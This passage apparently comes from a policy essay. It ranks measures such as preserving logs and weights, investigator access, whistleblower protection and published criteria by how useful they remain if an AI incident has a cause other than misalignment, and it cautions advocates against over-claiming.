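| Rank | Measure | Use if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserving logs and weights | Helps test every explanation, and can clear an innocent party. |
| 2 | Access for outside investigators | Can reveal bugs and bad decisions, if the terms cover staff as well as models. |
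| 3 | Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes ignored warnings, whatever the model was doing. |
| 4 | Litigation capacity | Helps victims of negligence or a defective product, but is of little use against a foreign state. |
| 5 | Draft legislation | Reporting and audit rules remain useful, but limits on development lose much of their justification. |
| 6 | Agreed criteria | Tell advocates to stop blaming misalignment. |
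| 7 | Trusted speakers | Can explain the real cause, if they are willing to drop the expected one. |
| 8 | Published predictions | Add little, except to show that the forecasters were wrong. |

Most of the measures near the top need a company's consent or an act of Congress, so advocates can't carry them out alone. They are also the easiest measures for people who don't worry about misalignment to support. A hospital's insurer would want the logs too, and so would a software supplier facing blame for somebody else's mistake.

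Criteria and predictions rank low on this test, but a small group could publish both within weeks. They are most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous and advocates are tempted to claim too much.
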